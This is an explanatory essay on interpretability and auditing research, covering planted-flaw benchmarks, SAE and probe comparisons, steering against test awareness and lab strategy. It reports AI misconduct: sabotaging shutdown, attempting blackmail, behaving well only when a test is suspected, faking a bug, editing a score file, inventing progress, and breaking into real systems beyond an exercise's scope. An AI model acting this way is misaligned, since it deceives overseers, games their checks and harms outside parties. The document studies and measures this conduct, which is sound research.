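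The tools weren't compared at exactly equal effort either. The agent wrote about the same number of tokens with each tool, but the limit excluded the tools' output. Scaffolded prefilling uses a second model to write prompts, and the activation oracle answers five questions at every token of 50 prompts. Training a tool can take far more compute than running either of these. The main training stage for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. A laboratory that counts only the auditor's tokens will therefore underestimate the compute that internal tools require.

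A lab that already has good black-box tools needs to know what internal access would add. AuditBench doesn't measure this because it gives the agent chat and only one other tool at a time. An internal tool with a lower success rate than prefilling could still be valuable if it caught behaviors that prefilling missed.

The NLA appears to raise the agent's success rate by roughly 10 percentage points. To distinguish success rates of 13 and 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need about 55 runs in each condition. The agent without an NLA also had no scaffolded black-box tools, so the result doesn't show how much an NLA would add to the best methods in AuditBench.

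### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training might affect the activations more diffusely. A method that detects recent narrow training well could therefore do well on AuditBench but badly on a real model.

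*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests interpretability tools on behavior that nobody planted. An agent reads a transcript and predicts whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed the model's answer. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma 3 27B, three leading models that read only the transcript scored between 0.79 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs did not improve any of the three models' predictions, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini 3.1 Pro's worse. The tools did not help on questions about Qwen3-8B either.

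That is strong evidence against assuming that success at finding planted flaws carries over to explaining ordinary behavior. But it doesn't settle whether internal tools can expose something a model is hiding. The model had no particular reason to hide the causes of its answers, so the transcript may have contained most of the useful information. Bazzani and Mossing also suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

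In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Red teams train their models not to reveal the flaw, whereas a model with an accidental flaw might reveal it in response to the right question. Even the best black-box methods depend on gaps in this training. Google DeepMind's team says that prefilling was the best available way to extract secret knowledge from models, and that it had not expected black-box methods to work so well. But having the model write the user's messages, which had worked in Anthropic's game, almost never worked on the Llama replication after it was trained not to reveal its flaw. Internal tools could become more valuable if models learn to resist every black-box method, although AuditBench's internal tools also did worse on its more resistant models.

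Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed flawed models with harmless decoys, and its one blue team misclassified most of the models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result on an easier task. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs, which had no training in concealment, and cleared both harmless models. An auditor with a false alarm rate of 50 percent would still clear both a quarter of the time.

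### When the benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark can't show much improvement from internal tools if black-box tools already succeed almost every time. On the model that opposes AI regulation, scaffolded prefilling leaves room for only 6 points of improvement. Scaffolded text completion succeeds in 86.6 percent of runs across all the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, so an internal tool could add at most about 13 points.

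The hardest group, models trained from conversations with the stronger training against confession, has the opposite problem. No tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on these models, and a benchmark this hard can't distinguish a tool that is nearly good enough from a useless one.

Better auditors can also remove the advantage of an internal tool. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen was better at identifying a writer's native language from the NLA's descriptions than from the writing itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the writing alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add. So the uplift measured for a tool in 2025 or 2026 could shrink even if the tool doesn't change, because a newer auditor could find the same flaw by reading the output.

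Publishing a game also makes it easier to win. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper on the 2025 game. Later models may have been trained on the paper, including its 52 invented preferences, and could then win from memory.

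## Results on real models compared with simpler methods

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can check their findings against a known answer, but developers need methods that work on ordinary models at a reasonable cost. Since 2025, several groups have compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and Anthropic has used internal tools to test models before release. In both cases, the value of a result depends on what a cheaper method would have found.

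### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help detect users who ask for something harmful. They chose this task because people outside interpretability care about it and SAEs might have an advantage on it. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even if the prompt contained a jailbreak that got the model to comply.

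They compared two kinds of classifier on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

```
linear probe:  score = w·x + b
SAE probe:     score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_k·f_k + b
```

The linear probe has a weight in w for each of the several thousand numbers in the activation x, while the SAE probe uses only the strengths f of k selected units, with k between 1 and 50.

The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. In an early version of this data, for example, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to treat question marks as a sign that a prompt was harmless. A probe that used a few units for concepts such as danger or violence seemed less likely to make that kind of mistake.

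Both probes were trained on 4,046 prompts. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including some that look harmful but aren't, and used two jailbreaks absent from training. It also had new kinds of harmless requests about harmful text. Some training prompts asked only how many words a harmful text contained, while some in the unfamiliar set asked the model to list synonyms or repeat the text in capitals.

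Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single SAE unit could fit the training data. With about 20 units, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

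They also trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations, to find out whether the SAE had discarded relevant information. The table gives the resulting drop in score:

| Prompts | Original SAE | SAE with extra chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 0.048 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for a probe on the original activations. The loss is barely detectable on new prompts of a familiar kind, so a laboratory that tested its dictionary only on those would have concluded that the SAE had kept all the information it needed.

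Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE would have trouble capturing it. Or these SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. SAEs also have units for accidental patterns, and sparsity does not particularly discourage a probe from using them. The researchers suspect a mixture of these causes, and are no longer sure that a perfect SAE should have won.

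The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team noticed the question-mark problem by looking at the SAE's units, then cleaned the data for both probes. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the accidental pattern and done worse.

### Comparisons on other tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with simpler methods across a wide range of datasets. SAE probes rarely won, and mainly did so when many training labels were wrong. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding accidental patterns and low-quality data, although SAEs had at first looked promising for this. For example, researchers could find an accidental pattern by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe.

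*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly seemed to give an improvement, which disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so a bias against SAEs is an unlikely explanation. But their study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

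Other groups found similar results. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than SAE probes did. They also cite negative results from Farrell and colleagues on unlearning (removing selected knowledge from a model) and from Wu and colleagues on steering. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random SAEs were as good as fully trained ones for editing a model's behavior, which is a reason for caution about successes.

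A few results favor SAEs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for them in detecting biology-related misuse. Their classifier used each unit's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from using the strongest activations on their own task, and suspect that a probe that learns which tokens to attend to would do as well.

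The clearest counterexample is work by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Google DeepMind, in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personally identifiable information. But the SAE did worse than the simpler method when the data were only in English. Many of the other successes with a clear baseline involved simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression, a pattern programmers use to search text.

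No single failure is strong evidence against SAEs, because nobody knows in advance which tasks suit them. Smith and colleagues find the overall record more worrying. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find important tasks on which they beat the alternatives. That is a fair inference about tasks with a known target, but these comparisons all start with labeled examples. An investigator looking for an unknown problem doesn't have the labeled examples that a linear probe needs.

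This fits Google DeepMind's view that SAEs are better for discovery than for studying a known target. In one project it supervised, researchers using SAEs to study hallucinations came across units that seemed to indicate whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these units made the model give made-up answers when it should have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to easy questions.

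Nobody had built a dataset of familiar and unfamiliar names for this purpose, because nobody had thought of the concept. A researcher could now collect such names and train a linear probe, which might well beat the original SAE units. A later benchmark would then rank the SAE below the probe, although the probe would not have existed without the SAE. Comparisons on known concepts therefore leave out the discovery of new ones, which seems to be the main contribution of SAEs. But that contribution is hard to measure without knowing how many of the same discoveries researchers would have made by reading outputs or inspecting ordinary probes.

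### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognized

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and measured a misalignment rate of 0 percent. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Nanda puts this case first among those that influenced DeepMind's approach, because an important safety test had stopped working and interpretability researchers found a way to repair part of it.

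Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, the method is

```
v  = x(seems like a test) − x(seems real)
x′ = x − α·v
```

The vector is the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts. Subtracting a scaled copy of it from the activations during a test should make the model less inclined to think it is being tested. With this change, the measured misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent.

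The obvious alternative, making the tests more realistic, is difficult. Google DeepMind points out that the model can recognize text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing new tests. SAEs did not beat the simple vector at steering against an abstract concept like this one, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to make it easier.

The 8 percent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The vector might contain more than awareness of being tested. If the prompt that seemed like a test also made the model think about ethics, subtracting the vector would weaken its ethical reasoning and cause bad behavior that would not otherwise occur. DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check.

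The result also depended on which vector the researchers used. DeepMind reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Perhaps those vectors stopped the model from voicing its suspicion without removing it, or perhaps the vectors that did lead to blackmail added something harmful. Choosing a vector because it produces misbehavior would make the measurement worthless, since a researcher could probably find such a vector for a well-behaved model too. DeepMind similarly says that researchers should optimize for suppressing awareness of the test, not for the misalignment rate.

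Even if the 8 percent is wrong, the original 0 percent was poor evidence about how the model would act in a situation it believed was real. Anthropic learned something important about its tests by looking inside the model, although it did not get a reliable new number.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic described another way to examine what a model is not putting into words. The Jacobian lens, which the company introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turns an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For an activation h at a given layer, the calculation is

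```
J       = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))
```

Here h_final is the activation after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h would change h_final. The researchers average it over many tokens in 1,000 texts to find what an activation tends to make the model say in general, not just its effect in one sentence. The model itself uses the matrix W_U to turn its final activation into a score for each token. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it were the final one.

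In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the layers, the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so "spider" was part of how the model reached its original answer.

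The researchers used the lens to repeat the test-awareness experiment on Sonnet 4.5. In the scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words of the latter kind, including "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

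The 95 percent confidence interval for the blackmail rate is about 4 to 12 percent after the change and 0 to 2 percent before it, so the increase is probably not due to chance. However, the runs used only six prompts. The confounder from the steering experiment could also apply here, because directions for words such as "fake" and "sham" may be involved in recognizing both dishonesty and tests. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that test awareness was one reason for Sonnet 4.5's good behavior, but clearly not the only one.

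### What the lens added to audits

Anthropic's researchers also applied the lens to transcripts from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing the score. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

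*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two more cases from the same audit. In one, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so, and the lens listed "secret". In the other, the model had a subagent approve one of its actions and then treated this as a person's approval, and the lens listed "fake" and "fraud".

A careful reader could have found much of this misconduct in the transcripts, which show the model editing the score file and approving its own action. The lens is more useful for telling whether the model knew what it was doing. This matters to developers because a model that confuses a score file with a system needs different training from one that deliberately falsifies results. But four case studies don't establish how often the lens gives the right diagnosis or whether it affected the decision to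 release the model.

A case from the earlier audit of Opus 4.5 better illustrates what a transcript can leave out. An auditor gave the model invented search results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. While it read the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took them for an attempt to manipulate it. This gives a plausible reason for the omission, which from the output alone might look like covering up bad news about its developer, but it doesn't excuse the invented progress.

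An auditor can't interpret a word like "fake" without knowing how often it appears when a model is behaving well. A comparison of four versions of a model on 40 ordinary coding prompts gives a partial baseline. The researchers looked for words such as "trick", "fraud" and "secretly". At the start of the response, the version without harmful training produced almost none of these words, while the versions trained toward cheating produced many.

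But the words were already common in a version that had only trained on documents about cheating, before the model learned to cheat on many tasks through reinforcement learning. So the lens may have picked up what the model had read as well as what it was disposed to do. A lab that trains its models on a lot of text about AI deception could get false alarms for the same reason.

The researchers also tried the lens on the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the user asked for the product of 17 and 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The lens clearly outperformed the logit lens, a simpler internal method, which found neither word in the model with the objective. However, the researchers knew which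 two words to count, while an auditor would have had to notice them among more ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

The advantage over the logit lens may be smaller elsewhere. The newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objection that Anthropic's own paper describes the logit lens as capturing "much of the workspace-like structure". However, Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in a commentary published by Anthropic, so those findings are not unique to Claude.

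The lens lists only single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several to express, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The researchers found that well-practiced skills, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, don't depend on the directions the lens reads. They warn that misbehavior might not depend on those directions either if the model has practiced it enough.

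### Incidents that text searches found

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of actual misconduct, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found these cases by searching text. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and the company later found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

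Running an internal tool on that many transcripts would have required saved activations or another pass through the model for each one. Searching the text takes much less compute, and web addresses are a good clue to this problem. Internal tools are therefore more likely to help explain incidents that leave a record in the text than to detect them. For example, an investigator might want to know whether the model still represented its situation as a simulation, and its written reasoning may not be enough to tell.

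The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another case in its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a security exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Here too, the model's actions were enough to reveal the problem. In both investigations, it was harder to work out what the incidents meant for the models' alignment.

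### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Sometimes reading a model's reasoning and changing its instructions is enough to explain its behavior. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Many readers took this as possible evidence of a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates the behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

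In the experiment, the model solves math problems and runs a command to get each new one. On the third request, it learns that the next request will shut it down, before it has submitted its answers. DeepMind counted the model as complying only if it made the next request immediately, so even looking around the file system first counted as a failure.

The researchers read the reasoning Gemini wrote after the shutdown message. When Gemini had been warned about a shutdown but still didn't comply, it always said that it needed to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its work. This suggested that it did not know which instruction took priority, so the researchers changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

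| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Explicit priority for shutdown over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. DeepMind's team thought internal methods would take a lot of resources to use on a model of Gemini's size, and did not need them. The prompt changes are better evidence about the cause than the written reasoning alone, because they would have failed if that reasoning had been misleading.

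The explanation is less complete for other models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and also finds that wording affects resistance, but the models differed greatly in how often they resisted. They were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important instructions there. Google DeepMind notes that even with its clearer wording, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted.

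A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that clear instructions may only have overridden worrying reasoning. In this account, the model recognizes that staying on would help it reach its goal, but complies because it gives explicit orders priority. Another commenter replies that trying to finish one task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation. Both accounts predict full compliance once the instructions are clear, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them. Full compliance is still good evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override instructions.

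Gemini also often suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. In the version with an advance warning, it considered this in 89 percent of the runs where it did not comply. Changing the instructions does not remove that suspicion. Steering addressed this kind of problem in Sonnet 4.5, so even here, internal methods might help predict what Gemini would do if it thought the shutdown was real.

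### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Most of the evidence about internal tools in Anthropic's audits comes from Anthropic itself, so outside reviews are particularly valuable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess the company's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Their best guess is that Anthropic is right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. But they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and they call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

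This verdict is only indirect evidence about interpretability, because the alignment assessment, where Anthropic uses tools that examine the model's internals, is one part of its argument for low risk. If that argument depends mainly on limited capabilities, then the alignment evidence as a whole is not yet strong enough to support a conclusion of low risk on its own. We can't tell from the overall verdict how much those tools contributed, or whether better ones would have changed the result.

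The review also did not independently test those tools. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the wider access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change while the company checked the text.

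For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on the report, Anthropic's system card, outside research, some nonpublic evidence from the company, and its own measurements of how long a task the models can complete. Those measurements informed METR's view of the models' capabilities and tendency to cheat, but they could not confirm what an activation means. To check a steering result or a reading from the lens, outsiders would need to run the method themselves and see the cases where it found nothing.

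Models' awareness of being tested also remains a problem. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Steering helped expose the problem in Sonnet 4.5, but it has not made Anthropic confident that the problem is solved.

### Who gets the credit for a simple method

Anyone judging a long-term program has to decide whether a simple method's success counts in the program's favor. Linear probes and steering vectors don't require a dictionary of features or a traced circuit. Google DeepMind describes the Sonnet 4.5 work as "model internals but not interpretability", because the team used activations to control the model rather than understand it.

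The DeepMind team still thinks interpretability researchers were the right people for the project, because they had learned how to work with a model's internals. This is a reasonable argument for employing such people, but a weaker one for the research they had spent most of their time on, unless they needed to do that research to learn the skill.

A program's results should be compared with what the laboratory would have achieved without it. Suppose one laboratory employs 20 people for three years to build dictionaries and trace circuits, and one of them then builds a useful steering vector in a month. Another laboratory employs three people who work only with probes and steering. If the smaller team would have built the same vector, the vector does not justify the cost of employing 17 more people, whose work has to be judged on its own results.

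Nobody has run this comparison, and the history of the Sonnet 4.5 work can support either side. The work began with open-ended curiosity about what would happen if the researchers steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. A team with less experience of model internals might never have asked that question. But DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's five-person group partly to research taste and partly to early access to new models and private training data, and a laboratory could give the same access to a team that had never trained an SAE.

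The Jacobian lens makes a better case for basic research. It came out of an attempt to understand how models hold and use concepts they don't express, and that work led to its use in audits. The researchers also checked their account with SAE features and found that the next layer amplified most the features that were most closely aligned with the lens's directions, but they didn't need an SAE to build the lens. The lens became useful even though its directions account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations and so would score poorly on reconstruction error.

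DeepMind's team expected SAEs to provide cleaner directions for steering and more robust probes, but on the tasks described here they generally did neither. A program that counts the Sonnet 4.5 vector as a success should also record that its more resource-intensive method performed worse than that vector. DeepMind did learn something useful from its negative result, because the linear probes it used as a baseline did very well. The team now sees many uses for them in monitoring that takes little compute, though a laboratory could have tested those probes without training any SAEs.

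## What laboratories decided, and on what evidence

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on harmful requests and gave SAE research a lower priority. In December it stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, and a year later Anthropic's team announced a shift in a similar direction. OpenAI kept its own ambitious project and explored buying an interpretability startup. A laboratory can move researchers off a project because the method is failing or because other work has become more urgent, and only the first reason counts against the method.

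### Google DeepMind and SAEs

Google DeepMind's team took up SAEs hoping to get a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other tasks easier. The team says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the October 2023 paper in which Anthropic introduced its SAE method, it learned little about whether SAEs could provide this. Researchers did establish that the method could be scaled up to frontier models without breaking.

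Nanda attributes the change to asking a different question. In early 2024 the team asked whether it was on track to decompose a model completely, and it had only "pretty mediocre metrics" to try to improve. Later it asked what it could do with an SAE, and the answers were clear enough to act on.

The team concluded that SAEs were useful, but not useful enough to justify the work the field was putting into them. This judgment depends partly on how much effort the alternatives take. An SAE that matches a steering vector on some task is a success by most standards, but the steering vector needs only a pair of prompts.

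DeepMind based this decision mainly on results from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success on them should predict success at the real goal. It doubts that it could have reached the same conclusion with any confidence without studying such tasks, and thinks it could have progressed much faster if it had used them to measure progress instead of reconstruction error and sparsity. The team's reconstruction scores improved during the about 17 months between Anthropic's paper and the decision, so those scores gave it no reason to stop.

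The decision still allowed some SAE research. The team is still enthusiastic about using SAEs to find evidence that a model is scheming, as in the auditing games. Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the team's public collection of SAEs, came out in December 2025, three weeks after the team announced its larger change of direction.

### From one method to the whole aim

Nanda had changed his mind about the aim well before that announcement. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin recorded a podcast interview with him, he no longer hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. The episode's summary suggests the lower target of detecting 90 percent of the concepts a model is using 90 percent of the time and letting other methods fill the gaps. Taken literally, this means detecting a given concept on a given occasion about 81 percent of the time, which would be very useful for monitoring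 but far too low for certification.

The December post gives several reasons for the change. One is that models had become more interesting to study, because researchers could now run experiments on questions that had been theoretical. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they recognized a test, but had hardly seen it happen before 2025. Researchers had also become better at planting such behavior in models on purpose.

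Another reason is disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, both the team's own and other people's, although the team grants that useful tools came out of it. It lists these obstacles:

- Superposition remains a problem, especially when a feature is spread over several layers.
- The part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct "shows no signs of going away".
- Self-repair makes it hard to learn what a component does by removing it.
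- Models increasingly work through long conversations and tool use, with random sampling at every token.
- Networks built to be interpretable show no signs of becoming cheap enough for frontier models.

These obstacles are different kinds of evidence. The reconstruction error is a measured shortfall in a particular method, while long conversations and tool use add to what researchers need to explain. A team that had explained everything GPT-2 computes for a single token would have met its original goal, but would still be far from explaining an agent that works for hours.

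DeepMind can cite reconstruction error as an obstacle even though it thinks nobody knows what a given error means. A complete account would leave almost nothing out, so a large error is good evidence that SAEs have not achieved complete reverse-engineering. But because a small reduction in the error is poor evidence that SAEs have become more useful, DeepMind wants people to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, as they would any other approach.

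The team now thinks its strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact. It cites Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an unusually clear example, but says in a footnote that its view is based on lessons from many projects and doesn't depend on this example. Those lessons are hard for outsiders to check. The people who judged the new approach more promising also chose the tasks, and nobody ran an ambitious program alongside it with the same staff and computing power.

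Deadlines also influenced the decision, because the team wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, and preferably within two to five in case artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives that soon. It would want frequent feedback from experiments even if AGI were 20 years away, so someone who expects slow progress in AI could still accept much of the argument.

### "One bet among several"

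DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not say it should stop. It cannot rule out that this work would succeed with more time and investment, but it thinks the next researcher deciding what to work on would probably do more good with a pragmatic project. The team answers the objection that it is just giving up with "Maybe?" and accepts that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, though not on making AGI safe.

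Advice about what the next researcher should work on depends on what others are already doing. DeepMind's impression is that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven basic science, but it finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular. Its members disagree about how much weight to give curiosity-driven work. If several large teams follow the same advice, too few people could be left working on ambitious reverse-engineering, and the post gives no threshold at which the advice would change.

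One commenter on Google DeepMind's post feared that asking researchers to plan for impact would steer them away from important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to do it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

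A long-time critic of mechanistic interpretability, who had left it out of a list of open problems in AI safety, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The DeepMind team partly agrees. It says that Rohin Shah was right about many of these points well before it was, and that several researchers outside the AI companies had made similar arguments. The critics deserve credit for foreseeing that the approach would disappoint its own practitioners by 2025, but this is weaker evidence on whether it could ever work.

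The team also denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. It says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact as it sees fit.

### Anthropic's update of December 2026

In an update dated December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team "have shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now focuses more on research it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also pursues new research on how models think, at different levels of abstraction.

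The update begins with Anthropic's current safety goals, which are to understand cases of misaligned behavior, catch them during training and deployment, and predict how future training will affect a model's alignment.

Lindsey is particularly concerned that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their thinking, people who read only their output will miss more problems.

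This changes the comparison between internal tools and simpler methods. Suppose reading a model's reasoning catches 80 percent of some kind of misconduct and an internal tool catches 50 percent. A developer who can use only one should read the reasoning. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, and reading it catches only 40 percent, the internal tool becomes the better choice even though it has not improved. DeepMind was able to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning and changing its instructions, but the same approach might not work on a model that does not write out its reasoning.

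Despite this greater need for internal monitoring, Anthropic does not yet consider its own reliable enough to be a main safeguard, according to a Chinese commentary on the update, 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026). It can already catch some problems that output monitoring might miss. This account is second-hand, but it fits the mixed results of internal tools in audits.

The other pressing need is to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was thinking, or on what in its situation led to the decision. His team has put a lot of work into these investigations, including those into the break-ins during security tests.

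新浪网 summarizes the methods for these investigations as changing the context, resampling the model's response, examining activations and locating the components involved. Anyone with access to the model's inputs and outputs can do the first two. AI research agents have also made early progress in locating components linked to some alignment problems.

### What happened to the older agenda

Lindsey describes full understanding of models as the team's historical focus and attributes the shift away from it to "several developments". The first ones listed concern what safety work needs. None of these is a bad result for the older agenda, so they do not amount to an admission that it failed. The Chinese commentary says researchers came to see complete reverse-engineering as extremely difficult and perhaps impossible in the short term, but it cites no quotation or experiment from Anthropic.

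Anthropic's earlier publications report some disappointing results. Its researchers thought they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and their attribution graphs were satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts. Results like these probably influenced the decision, but the update doesn't show how much they mattered compared with the incidents and the changes in written reasoning.

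The team continues its basic research but now emphasizes model cognition and generalization, which is how training on one set of examples affects behavior in new situations. The work behind the Jacobian lens is part of this research, which doesn't require listing every feature. Research on basic units also continues elsewhere at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap published their study of neurons as safety tools as part of the company's Fellows program, ten days before the update.

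Much of the shift happened before Lindsey announced it. His group had steered Sonnet 4.5 more than a year earlier. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these findings with other methods.

Lindsey's approach also differs somewhat from the one DeepMind recommends. According to DeepMind's post, his group picks an interesting behavior and follows its curiosity, using whatever tools seem promising, until it understands the behavior. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind considers the group unusually successful at this. The two laboratories therefore agree more about which problems to study than about how to choose the next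 experiment.

### OpenAI's sparse circuits and its dealings with Goodfire

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared on December 5, 2025, four days after DeepMind's post. Gao had just helped OpenAI publish its sparse-circuit research. The two teams largely agree on the facts, since OpenAI's researchers also think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. DeepMind counts this against the ambitious approach, while Gao wants to understand a small model fully first.

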